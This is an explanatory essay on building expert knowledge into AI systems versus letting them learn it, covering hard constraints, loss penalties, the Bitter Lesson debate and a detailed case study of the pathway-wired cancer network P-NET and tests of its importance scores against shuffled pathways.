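# Building expert knowledge into AI systems or letting them learn it: what each does for safety

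## What it means to build expert knowledge into a system

An AI system can learn from data, adjusting itself until its outputs fit many examples, or its designers can build in what experts in the field have already worked out. Most systems mix the two. A team predicting how a cancer will develop can let a program search patients' genes for any pattern, or it can first structure the program around a database of which genes act together and then let it learn.

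Researchers have argued for decades over the right mixture of built-in and learned knowledge. Until the 1980s most of them wrote knowledge down as symbols and rules; from the 1990s learning from data became more popular. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods that combine the two, goes back as far as the 1950s, when weather forecasters combined physical models with statistical ones.

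People who rely on a system want to know beforehand what it will not do, and afterwards why it acted as it did. Building in knowledge that experts have checked and designers have fixed in place seems to offer both. But a system with a built-in database can also repeat the database's mistakes, however much data it processes.

### What training can and cannot change

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum (for example, turning negative values into zero) and passes the result on. The weights start out random. In training, a computer runs an example through the network and calculates the loss L, a number that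 measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then uses calculus to find the slope ∂L/∂w for every weight w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The computer moves each weight a small step against its slope, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process with more examples, often millions of times. Nobody chooses the final weights, of which a large network has billions, and working out from them why the network gave a particular answer is a research field of its own.

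Training can change every weight in a network, but not which units are connected, which outputs the program may print, or what happens to an output after the network produces it. Knowledge that designers fix in these places is built-in structure. Knowledge that only pushes the weights in some direction is a soft prior, which enough contrary data can override.

Surveys usually sort the methods by where knowledge enters: the training data, the architecture, the loss, or a check on the finished model's output. Von Rueden and colleagues use this division, and so does *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021). For safety, it matters more whether training can override the knowledge, and there are four places where it cannot.

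Designers can build expert knowledge into a system's wiring. In the cancer example, they leave out every connection that has no counterpart in the database. This guarantees that a gene feeds only into the processes the database links it to, but not that the system's predictions are correct. Designers can also use expert knowledge to restrict a system's outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that a grammar or list forbids, so the finished text fits the grammar, though it may still be false.

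Designers can also put a safety filter between a robot's controller and its motors. The filter checks each proposed action and changes any that would break a stated condition, such as a minimum distance from people. Its guarantee is only as good as its information about the robot and its surroundings. Finally, designers can split a system into modules and specify what information passes between them. Engineers then know what information a module receives and can test or replace it separately, though the inside of a learned module is as hard to understand as any other neural network. In all four places, the guarantee covers only what the designers wrote down.

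### Training towards a goal

The softer routes all work through the weights. Take a laboratory heater run by a neural network, which should never bring a solvent to the boil. Its designers could show it many examples of gentle heating. They could also add a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_data(θ) + ρ · L_penalty(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L_data measures the fit to the examples, L_penalty grows with every degree above the boiling point, and ρ sets how much the penalty counts. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes this as the default way to enforce constraints in deep learning, and shows that it can fail because training calculates the penalty only at the points it checks. In an experiment with a curve that was supposed to rise everywhere, the penalty fell to zero while the curve still dipped between those points. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), success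 depends on the penalty weight, how well the optimisation went and how much of the range the training data cover. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the next output will satisfy the constraint.

The alternative is to let the network propose a temperature and then cut anything above the limit down to the limit. With one upper bound this takes a line of code. With many tangled constraints it takes real mathematics, and Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, offer one method. Their last layer replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations near the network's output, takes a cautious step towards the permitted region, and repeats. If V₀ is the size of the violation at the start (half the sum of the squared excesses), then after k steps

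V_k ≤ (1 − 2μc)^k · V₀

where μ and c are positive constants that depend on the constraints and on how cautious the steps are. The violation shrinks at least by a fixed factor each time, so enough steps bring it below any tolerance. But the proof assumes that the constraints are smooth, that the violation does not level off before reaching its minimum, and that a permitted output exists at all. A guarantee by design is a theorem, and someone has to check that its assumptions hold in the laboratory.

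Written principles are also a soft route, even when their wording is strict. The best-known example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic's post introducing it explains that Claude uses the text to write practice conversations, produce responses in line with it and rank possible responses, and that later models can train on the results. The principles therefore reach a model through its weights. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect them, and Anthropic's web page for the constitution still carried this warning in late November 2026. The constitution contains a few "hard constraints", such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. These are strictly worded, but the constitution by itself imposes them only through training. A filter that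 blocked such answers after the model had written them would be built-in structure. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as a formal framework for model behaviour.

### Predictable and auditable

A system is predictable if someone can state, before it runs, what it will or will not do for a specified range of inputs. It is auditable if an outsider can find out why it gave an output and which part to correct. A system can have either property without the other. The heater with a cut-off is predictable in the most important respect, because it will not heat any solvent with a known limit above that limit. But it is hardly auditable, because if it ruins a sample by holding it at 61 °C, nobody can identify which of its weights was responsible.

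Askell and colleagues weigh a related choice between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgment. They think rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, but fail in situations nobody foresaw. They mostly prefer judgment and keep firm rules for cases where mistakes would have very serious consequences.

MYCIN was an expert system, a type of program that was the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed it at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. They questioned physicians about how they reasoned and turned the answers into several hundred if-then rules. A typical rule was that if an organism had a certain stain and shape and grew without oxygen, there was some evidence that it belonged to a certain group. Each rule included a number for the strength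 of the evidence. The program started with a question, such as which organism was present, looked for rules that could answer it, and prompted the physician for the facts those rules needed. To see the reasons for its answer, the physician could have the program print the rules it had used.

Systems built from hand-written rules could be audited closely, but they took a lot of work to build and maintain. Interviews with experts were slow, and experts often could not explain what they did. Because the conclusion of one rule served as input to others, an engineer who added or corrected a rule had to check what else it affected. In a large collection of rules, it became hard to predict how the whole system would behave. Someone also had to rewrite the rules as medical knowledge changed. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge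 by hand, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) notes that Cyc took large investments and remained incomplete.

### Four ways a source can fail

Built-in knowledge comes from a curated source, meaning a database, rule book or formula that experts have checked. An inherited error is a mistake the system makes because that source is faulty or used wrongly. If the heater takes its limits from a table of solvents, inherited errors can arise in four ways.

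- An entry is wrong. Ethanol boils at 78 °C, but someone swapped the digits and typed 87.
- An entry is missing. The laboratory bought a new solvent last month and the table has no line for it. What happens next depends on whether the designers made the program stop in such a case or carry on without a limit.
- An entry is outdated. The safety authority has lowered the permitted temperature for a solvent since the table came out.
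- A right entry is applied where it does not hold. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and at about 90 °C in a laboratory 3,000 metres up.

These faults need different remedies. Comparing the table with a better one will expose the swapped digits, but checking every line will not reveal a missing one. The outdated limit passed its check when it was entered, so only repeating the check can catch it. The boiling point of water will pass every check, because the fault is in how it is used. More training data will not fix any of the four, because training cannot change the cut-off.

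Gao and colleagues propose storing each piece of knowledge as a record κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ), where c is the content, f is the form in which it is kept, C is the conditions under which it holds, π is its provenance, and ρ is its status, including its version and how well supported it is. Recording the conditions helps prevent misuse at altitude, provenance lets someone trace the swapped digits to their origin, and a version number can show that a limit is old. No format can supply a missing entry, however. Gao and colleagues also observe that in practice people often leave out conditions and provenance.

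### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building knowledge in comes from Sutton (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computing power are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Within a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available. Search and learning can use it, while hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system and make the added computation harder to use.

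In each of Sutton's examples, expert knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that relied on search or statistics instead. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

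The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, pointing to convolutional networks, then the great success of image recognition. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so a cat in the left corner produces the same response as a cat in the right, but at a different position in the layer's output. Human designers built this in because they knew that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks thought that making a network learn it would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. He also argued that letting a system learn everything only moves the human work into choosing the architecture and labelling the data.

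Sutton had in fact allowed for convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep. A year later, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested how much it helps in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut each picture into square patches and fed them to a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which had to learn almost all spatial relations from scratch. When trained on the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, the transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but with 300 million images it did better. One of their transformers reached 87.76% on ImageNet after 680 processor-days of initial training, compared with 87.54% after 9,900 processor-days for a leading convolutional network trained on the same images. Brooks was right that convolution saves data, but wrong that doing without it takes more computation,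 at least when 300 million images are available.

The result does not hold everywhere. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that calculate the forces between atoms, where models with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage as they grew. This is probably because those symmetries have no exceptions, so when a molecule rotates, the forces always rotate with it. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that Sutton's reasoning assumes unlimited data from an unchanging world, and that simple methods with expert knowledge do better when conditions shift. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small language models and found that adapting one component to the type of text improved results on all seven of their datasets. That supports Brooks on the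 value of structure, but it is weaker support for expert knowledge, because the researchers had the computer learn the adapted component from data, and nobody has yet tried the method on large models.

These disputes are all about performance, and Sutton's claim is about how performance changes as computing power grows. It doesn't address what anyone can guarantee about a system or find out about it afterwards. Transformers overtook convolutional networks but lack one of their guarantees. When an object moves within an image, the arithmetic of a convolutional layer makes its response move with the object, so engineers can predict this in advance. A transformer has to learn this behavior and may learn it imperfectly.

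Some designers make the opposite trade, accepting possibly lower average accuracy in return for a smaller risk of catastrophic errors. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, where they built a detector for overshooting tops, the domes on storm clouds that often accompany severe weather. For each measured feature of a satellite pixel, such as the texture of the cloud, the detector looks up a score in a table. It adds the scores, converts the sum into a probability and flags the pixel if the probability is at least 0.5. The scores are set by training, but a meteorologist can read them, see which one decided the result and change it without retraining the detector. The detector was less accurate than more complex ones.

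## A cancer classifier wired from a pathway database

In 2021 researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and other institutions published P-NET, a neural network that predicts from a prostate tumour's DNA whether the tumour is primary (still in the prostate) or has spread. They copied its wiring from Reactome, a public pathway database in which curators record which genes and molecules act together in each biological process. DCell, a 2018 model of yeast growth, had already used similar wiring, but *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a 2025 review of 86 papers, counts P-NET among the central works of the field, and several later models build on it.

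Doctors treat advanced prostate cancer by cutting off androgens, the male hormones that make it grow. In some patients the cancer becomes castration-resistant, meaning it grows despite the treatment. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, used data on 1,013 tumours, 680 primary and 333 castration-resistant. For each gene, the data show whether the tumour had a mutation, extra copies of the gene (an amplification) or missing copies (a deletion).

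### From genes to an outcome

In P-NET, each gene has its own node that receives three inputs: mutation, amplification and deletion. The gene nodes feed into five layers of pathway nodes, which represent 3,007 pathways in all. Reactome arranges pathways as parents and children, so the processes become broader from the lower layers to the higher ones. An extra unit after each hidden layer outputs a prediction between 0 and 1, and P-NET averages these predictions to get its final answer.

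A mask keeps the wiring in line with Reactome. For each layer the designers wrote a matrix M, with a 1 wherever Reactome records a link and a 0 everywhere else. The output of the layer is

y = f[(M * W)ᵀ x + b]

where x is the layer's input, W holds the weights, b is a constant added at each node, and f is the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The asterisk means that each entry of M multiplies the matching entry of W. In a toy version with three genes and two pathways, where the database lists TP53 and MDM4 under the first pathway and AR under the second, the calculation looks like this:

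```
           M              W              M * W
TP53     1   0        0.8   0.3        0.8   0
MDM4     1   0        0.5  -0.4        0.5   0
AR       0   1       -0.2   0.9        0     0.9
```

If the gene nodes have the values 0.5, 0 and 1, and b is zero, the first pathway node receives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and passes on tanh(0.4), or about 0.38. The value of AR has no effect on this result. Training can't restore the deleted connection because the mask multiplies its weight by zero. Changing the weight therefore doesn't change the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is always zero.

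The mask removes nearly all the possible connections between nodes. P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a dense network with the same nodes, in which every node connects to every node in the next layer, would have more than 270 million.

### How importance scores work

To find out which nodes mattered, Elmarakeby and colleagues used a method called DeepLIFT. It compares the network's output t for a tumour with its output t₀ for a reference input, and shares out the difference among the n nodes of a layer:

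t − t₀ = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Suppose the output is 0.3 for the reference and 0.9 for the tumour. DeepLIFT might attribute 0.4 of the 0.6 difference to AR, 0.25 to TP53 and −0.05 to a third gene. DeepLIFT works backwards from the output, splitting the change in each node among that node's inputs in proportion to what each input added to the sum.

The researchers then calculated each node's importance score by adding up its shares over all the tumours in the test set and dropping any minus sign from the total. A gene that raises the output for some tumours and lowers it for others can therefore score low, even if it has a large effect on the output for each one.

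Some nodes belong to very many pathways and might score highly for that reason alone. To correct for this, Elmarakeby and colleagues divided a node's score by its number of direct connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average.

The highest-scoring genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, already known drivers of prostate cancer. AR is the gene for the androgen receptor, through which male hormones act on the tumour. The list also included less expected genes, such as MDM4 and FGFR1.

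### How well P-NET predicted

P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it had a 93% chance of scoring a randomly chosen metastatic tumour higher than a randomly chosen primary one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Older and simpler methods, namely logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, did worse. On tumours from two other studies, P-NET correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones. Some of its mistakes may be useful, because patients whose primary tumours it wrongly classed as resistant were more likely to show signs of the cancer returning.

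The comparison with a dense network is more relevant to whether built-in knowledge helps. Elmarakeby and colleagues gave a dense network the same number of weights as P-NET and trained both on sets of 100 to 811 tumours. P-NET had the higher average AUC at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 500 tumours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in image recognition, where built-in structure helped most when examples were scarce. The data covered only about a thousand patients, too few to tell whether the dense network would have overtaken P-NET with far more.

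In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) independently confirmed the main results. They ran the original code, rewrote it because it depended on outdated software, and trained each version from 30 different sets of starting weights. It is less clear whether the biological content of the wiring matters. Pedersen and colleagues found that P-NET did better than copies with shuffled connections, but *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) found no such advantage across a range of pathway-wired models.

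Pedersen and colleagues also trained networks of another type on the same patients, with knowledge from a different database built into their structure. The best of these was nearly as accurate as P-NET overall. But for 50 of the 102 test patients, its predicted probability of metastasis differed from P-NET's by at least 10%, and retraining from new starting weights did not remove the differences. A doctor can predict from the wiring how information will travel through either model, but not which patients the model will get wrong.

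### MDM4 in the laboratory

MDM4 was the most interesting of the unexpected genes. Its protein can block p53, the tumour suppressor that TP53 encodes. Elmarakeby and colleagues found that strong amplification of MDM4 was more common in resistant tumours than in primary ones. They also looked at an earlier experiment in which biologists had overexpressed 17,255 gene sequences in prostate cancer cells, and found that extra MDM4 was associated with resistance to enzalutamide, a drug that blocks the androgen receptor.

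The researchers then used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines. After 12 days, these cells were about 50 to 80% less viable than control cells. A drug that inhibits MDM4 and a related protein worked better on cells with intact TP53 than on cells with mutated TP53. This fits the proposed mechanism, because releasing p53 helps only if p53 is functional.

These experiments make it credible that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer, at least in cell cultures, but they are weaker evidence that importance scores are reliable in general. In the control cells, the edit targeted a jellyfish gene that human cells don't have, so the experiment did not compare MDM4 with low-scoring genes. Disabling some of those might also have harmed the cells.

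### Wrong and missing connections

Elmarakeby and colleagues acknowledged that P-NET's pathways are "hardcoded", so the model depends on the quality of the annotations, the database entries that assign genes to pathways. They suggested trying other sources, such as the KEGG pathway database.

Training can compensate for only some of the errors that such a network inherits from Reactome. If Reactome wrongly assigns a gene to a pathway, the mask allows a connection that should not exist, but training can shrink its weight towards zero. Training cannot add a real link that Reactome lacks, because the mask permanently holds that weight at zero.

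In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) tested the milder case in a network that models signalling inside cells. They added 100 random connections to each model and trained 50 models for every setting on three datasets. When the loss included a strong enough penalty on large weights, training shrank the false connections more than the ones from the database. The researchers conclude that including doubtful links is safer than leaving them out, because most networks of this kind cannot add a missing link. But real database errors are probably harder to remove than random connections, because curators are more likely to enter wrong links that look plausible.

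### Retraining the network 50 times

A network's starting weights depend on a random seed, an arbitrary number the programmer enters. The published P-NET used the seeds 234 and 20080808. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained it with 50 other seeds but the same data and wiring. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, so their importance scores were as likely to be right as the original's.

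Many nodes kept roughly the scores they had in the published network, but a considerable number did not. In each of the two highest layers, the node originally ranked first now ranked second. This happens because several inputs often carry much the same information. A network can predict equally well using any of them, and its starting weights determine which one it uses. The problem was far worse in DTox, a pathway-wired network for predicting whether chemicals are toxic. The correlation between the scores of two retrained copies ranged from 0.98 down to −0.98, at which point one copy's ranking was nearly the reverse of the other's.

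Averaging the scores over many runs reduces this chance variation, but not a bias that is the same in every run. Esser-Skala and Fortelny designed two more experiments to look for such a bias.

### Scores that come from the wiring

One experiment used artificial genetic data in which every gene was mutated and amplified in every metastatic tumour and normal in every primary one, so any single gene was enough to tell the two apart. Because the inputs were equally informative, any difference between the nodes' importance scores had to come from the structure of the network. Some nodes still scored much higher than others, and the same ones did so each time the network was retrained. The top nodes scored far higher on the real data than on the artificial data, which suggests that their importance did not come from the network's structure alone. Many lower-ranked nodes scored at least as high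 on the artificial data as on the real data.

In the other experiment, they kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" at random. This left nothing to learn that would hold for new tumours, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. But the importance scores were about as large as before and again similar from run to run. They had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the true labels, compared with 0.25 for the artificial genetic data.

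The reason is that a node for a broad pathway may collect signals from hundreds of genes, and a node for a narrow one from only a few. If n genes each add an independent positive or negative amount of similar size, the typical size of the sum grows with √n. The signal at a node fed by 400 genes is therefore about ten times as large as at a node fed by four, before the tanh function compresses it. Small changes in the weights of the node with more genes move the output more, so training tends to use that node and DeepLIFT gives it a larger share of the difference, even if the pathway has nothing to do with cancer.

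Esser-Skala and Fortelny compared the scores with several measures of a node's position. The scores rose with reachability, the number of nodes from which a signal can reach the node, and with betweenness, the number of shortest routes through the network that pass through it. They were less closely related to the number of direct connections. This explains why P-NET's built-in adjustment was not enough. It accounts only for a node's immediate neighbours, while the bias builds up over whole routes.

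Gene nodes all have the same three inputs, so they differ in what they feed into. TP53 is involved in many processes and has many routes to the outcome. The number of links a gene has may also partly reflect how much it has been studied. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, an October 2026 review of graph-based models for drug discovery, points out that well-studied subjects take up more room in databases built from published research. Methods that score importance from the graph alone cannot distinguish a node that has many links because of its biology from one that has many links because many people have written about it.

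### Correcting the scores

Shuffled labels also offer a way to correct the scores. Esser-Skala and Fortelny averaged each node's score over the retrained networks and subtracted its average score with shuffled labels:

corrected score = score with true labels − score with shuffled labels

Before subtracting, they put both sets of scores on the same scale. A positive result means the node matters more than expected from its position.

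AR scored strongly positive, as expected in a cancer that depends on androgens. MDM4 was also positive, which agrees with the laboratory tests. TP53 turned negative, although it had been one of the well-known genes whose high scores seemed to confirm that P-NET worked. The negative score means that TP53 would have scored highly in this network even with shuffled labels, not that it is unimportant in prostate cancer. A great deal of other evidence shows that it is important. The correction may lower the scores of such genes too much. Once both sets of scores are on the same scale, a node that always ranks first with shuffled labels cannot get a positive score, even if it is a real cause of the disease.

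For a broader test, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. They compared the importance scores for each pair of cancers.

| Importance scores | Correlation between pairs of cancers |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Corrected | −0.02 to 0.47 |

The raw scores were similar whichever cancer the data came from. The shuffled-label results suggest that much of this similarity came from the wiring, although cancers also share some mechanisms. A researcher who looked only at the raw scores for breast cancer could have mistaken an effect of Reactome's structure for a finding about the disease.

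The fall in correlation does not prove that the corrected scores are right, since adding random noise to the scores would lower it too. The results for AR and MDM4 are a better sign, but they cover only two genes. Esser-Skala and Fortelny note that explanations, unlike predictions, have no agreed set of correct answers to check them against.

### When a ranking can be trusted

Researchers from the P-NET group have since created such answers artificially. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025), Miller, Roman and colleagues took real mutation data from prostate tumours, split the tumours at random into two groups, and made mutations of one gene more common in one group. Whenever P-NET distinguished the groups better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. When its predictions were close to chance, the gene's rank was uninformative.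 Even with no difference between the groups, the chosen gene rose in the ranking if its mutations were common.

Inherited mutations in the gene BRCA2 contribute to metastatic prostate cancer. When Miller and colleagues added inherited variants to the tumour data in the same paper, BRCA2's rank rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes, although the predictions got no better. With inherited variants alone, BRCA2 ranked first, but P-NET predicted poorly, so by the standard of the simulations that rank should count for little.

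Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, rebuilt the network and measured how stable its list of the 20 most important genes was. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes that two lists share by the total number of distinct genes across them. If two lists of 20 share 15 genes, the index is 15/25, or 0.6. P-NET was more stable than dense networks but much less stable than random forests (large collections of decision trees) and support vector machines. Those simpler models were only slightly less accurate. Someone who needs a repeatable list of genes may therefore do better with a random forest, though it has no pathway nodes to inspect.

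P-NET's pathway scores were steadier than those of a network with random connections. Glettig and colleagues take this as a sign that the connections represent relevant biology. The steadiness could also come from the bias that Esser-Skala and Fortelny found, because their scores from shuffled labels were steady too. Reactome has nodes with very many connections, which a randomly connected network would mostly lack. These nodes could score highly in every run whether or not they are relevant. Repeating the comparison with shuffled labels would help separate the two explanations.

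Dense networks produce even less stable rankings than pathway-wired ones, so the problem is not specific to pathway wiring. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) worked with ordinary networks trained on molecules from virus-infected lung cells. They argue that researchers need to allow for the random steps in training, such as the choice of starting weights, to avoid wrongly classing a molecule as important or unimportant. The small size of biological datasets is one likely cause of the instability.

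A common remedy is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. In *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025) trained 2,560 pathway-wired models on breast cancer data with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. More dropout made the pathway scores more alike from run to run, with a sharp rise between 70 and 80%. Beyond that point the models predicted less well, different pathways became important, and the pathways became more similar to one another, so the scores were more repeatable but less informative.

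### Named nodes and auditing

P-NET's named nodes make it partly auditable. An outsider can list with certainty every gene that feeds into a pathway node. If a curator finds a wrong entry in Reactome, an engineer can identify the corresponding connection, change the mask and retrain the network.

The names are less informative about what the nodes do. A node labelled "cell cycle checkpoints" receives signals from the right genes, but the loss only measures whether the model correctly predicts primary or metastatic cancer, not whether the node's value follows checkpoint activity in the tumour. That value may be any mixture of the genes' signals that helps the prediction. Importance scores add a second uncertainty, because a high score can come from the data, the wiring or the random seed, and an auditor cannot tell which from the published ranking alone.

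Defenders of pathway wiring can reply that the problem is measurable and that the correction works reasonably well. Fixed wiring also makes the checks easier. Each node represents the same pathway in every retrained copy, so researchers can average its scores and compare them with a control. In an ordinary dense network, hidden node 17 in one copy has no particular relation to hidden node 17 in another. *Statistical testing for uncertainty of P-NET by DeepLIFT* (Goo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by shuffling labels and genes to test which of P-NET's scores are statistically significant.

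The checks also take little computing power. Esser-Skala and Fortelny ran all their training on a business laptop. But when they reviewed 25 such models in 2023, they found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly, and only one whose developers had compared its explanations with those it gave when trained on shuffled labels.

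## Real pathways tested against random ones

P-NET's mask deletes nearly all the possible connections and uses Reactome to choose which ones remain. A network with few connections has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in a small group of patients, so the deletions could help even if the remaining connections had no biological meaning. Comparing P-NET with a dense network cannot separate the effect of sparsity (a high share of missing connections) from the effect of the biology, because a dense network has neither.

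A randomised control can separate the effect of curated knowledge from the effect of sparsity. Researchers keep the model, the data and the number of connections the same, but replace the curated connections with random ones and retrain. If the model now predicts worse, the curated knowledge was helping. If it predicts equally well, any advantage over a dense network came from sparsity.

### How to shuffle a pathway database

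Researchers shuffle the 1s in the mask's grid of 1s and 0s, then train again with the same settings. The result from one shuffle or one split of the patients might be due to luck, so they should repeat the test with other shuffles and splits and compare the averages.

Much depends on what the shuffle leaves alone. In this invented example, four genes have six links to three pathways:

```
         Real        Same number   Same pathway   Same number of
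         database    of links      sizes          links per node
         1  2  3     1  2  3       1  2  3        1  2  3
TP53     1  1  1     0  1  0       1  0  0        1  1  1
MDM4     1  0  0     1  1  0       0  1  1        0  1  0
AR       0  1  0     1  1  0       1  0  1        0  0  1
PTEN     0  0  1     1  0  0       0  1  0        1  0  0
```

If the shuffle keeps only the number of links, pathway 3 can end up empty and TP53 can drop from three pathways to one. Network scientists call the result an Erdős–Rényi graph. A stricter shuffle keeps two genes in every pathway but still changes the number of pathways each gene belongs to. The strictest version, degree-preserving rewiring, keeps that number the same too. The computer picks two links, such as MDM4 to pathway 1 and AR to pathway 2, and swaps their pathways, so that MDM4 is linked to pathway 2 and AR to pathway 1. It repeats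 this many times.

The shuffling method matters because some genes, such as TP53, have many links. If a loose shuffle removes most of TP53's links, accuracy may fall because an informative gene is less connected, rather than because the curators' groupings were right. Degree-preserving rewiring keeps each gene's number of links and changes only the groupings.

Few researchers seem to run any of these tests. Selby and colleagues reviewed 86 papers in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*. In 56, researchers compared a pathway-wired model with a traditional method other than a neural network, in 54 with a neural network that had no biological wiring, and in 22 with another pathway-wired design. The review doesn't count comparisons with random wiring separately, but they must be among the 54. Besides Pedersen and colleagues' test of P-NET, it describes only one comparison with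 a network of matching sparsity. Unlike in the P-NET test, the network without biological wiring did about as well as the pathway-wired model, DrugCell, which predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs.

### Fifteen models retrained with shuffled pathways

The broadest test comes from Isabella Caranzano and colleagues at the University of Turin, in *Sparsity is All You Need*. They collected 20 pathway-based models but could run only 15, because the others lacked public code or usable data. They split each dataset into training and test samples 20 different ways, and on each split they trained one version of the model with the real pathways and one with shuffled pathways. The shuffling preserved the number of genes in each pathway, but not the number of pathways each gene belonged to.

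In all 15 cases the shuffled version did as well as the real one or better. Five of the results show the range:

| Model and task | Samples | Measure | Real | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BINN, disease type from proteins | 197 | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937 to 0.958 |
| PASNet, long or short survival | 464 | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PINNet, Alzheimer's disease | 467 | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| P-NET, primary or metastatic | 1,011 | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
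| PathDNN, drug sensitivity | 198,929 | Variation explained | 0.801 | 0.806 |

Where the table gives a range, the researchers tried more than one kind of shuffle, such as shuffling the links between genes and pathways or the links between pathways. PINNet shows why the control is needed. Its developers had reported that it beat networks without biological wiring, but its average score is the same with random pathways.

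In three models, MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN, the shuffled version was significantly better, but only by 0.005 to 0.013. MPVNN's results also varied widely between cancers, with real wiring about 0.11 ahead in liver cancer and about 0.10 behind in colorectal cancer. These three results are weak evidence that real pathways do harm. More importantly, the averages for real and shuffled wiring did not differ by much more than 0.02 in any of the 15 models.

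Caranzano and colleagues repeated the test with 30 different shuffles in five of the models and found that the first shuffle was typical, so a lucky shuffle does not explain the result. They also removed the most predictive inputs step by step, in case a few strong genes were masking the value of the pathways, but the real pathways still showed no advantage. A small advantage could have gone unnoticed, because PASNet's AUC typically varied by about 0.07 from one division of the patients to the next, which makes a benefit of 0.01 hard to detect.

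To test whether biology helps by setting the right amount of sparsity, the researchers trained random networks with between 60% and 99% of the connections missing. Pathway databases usually leave out 97 to 99%. In BINN and DeepKEGG, another level of sparsity did significantly better than the database's own, and in the other three models the database's level was about as good as the best. Nothing suggests that the sparsity of a pathway database is specially suited to learning, though some of the best level's lead may be luck, since the researchers chose it using the test results.

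### Why random connections can be good enough

It may seem odd that a network can work with its genes in meaningless groups. Suppose that 5% of all genes carry some useful signal about a disease, and that each pathway node receives 50 genes at random. The chance that a node gets at least one useful gene is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Nearly every node then includes some useful genes. Training can raise the weights of those genes and lower the weights of the others, and the later layers can combine the nodes' outputs.

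Real pathways should have an advantage when the signal is weak and spread over genes that act together. For example, a disease might raise each gene in a 25-gene pathway by 0.4, while each gene also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the genes then rises by 25 × 0.4 = 10 and has a standard deviation of √25 = 5, so the disease shifts it by two standard deviations. If a shuffle scatters these genes so that a node has one of them and 24 unrelated genes, the node's sum rises by only 0.4, with the same standard deviation of 5. The network could still recover the signal by learning the right weights, but it would need more examples.

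### Results in favour of real pathways

Pedersen and colleagues trained P-NET with Reactome's connections from 30 sets of starting weights, and with permuted connections from 30 sets. They kept the sparsity and the number of weights the same. On 102 test patients, the permuted networks scored significantly lower on AUPR, which depends on how many metastatic tumours a model finds and how many of the tumours it flags are metastatic.

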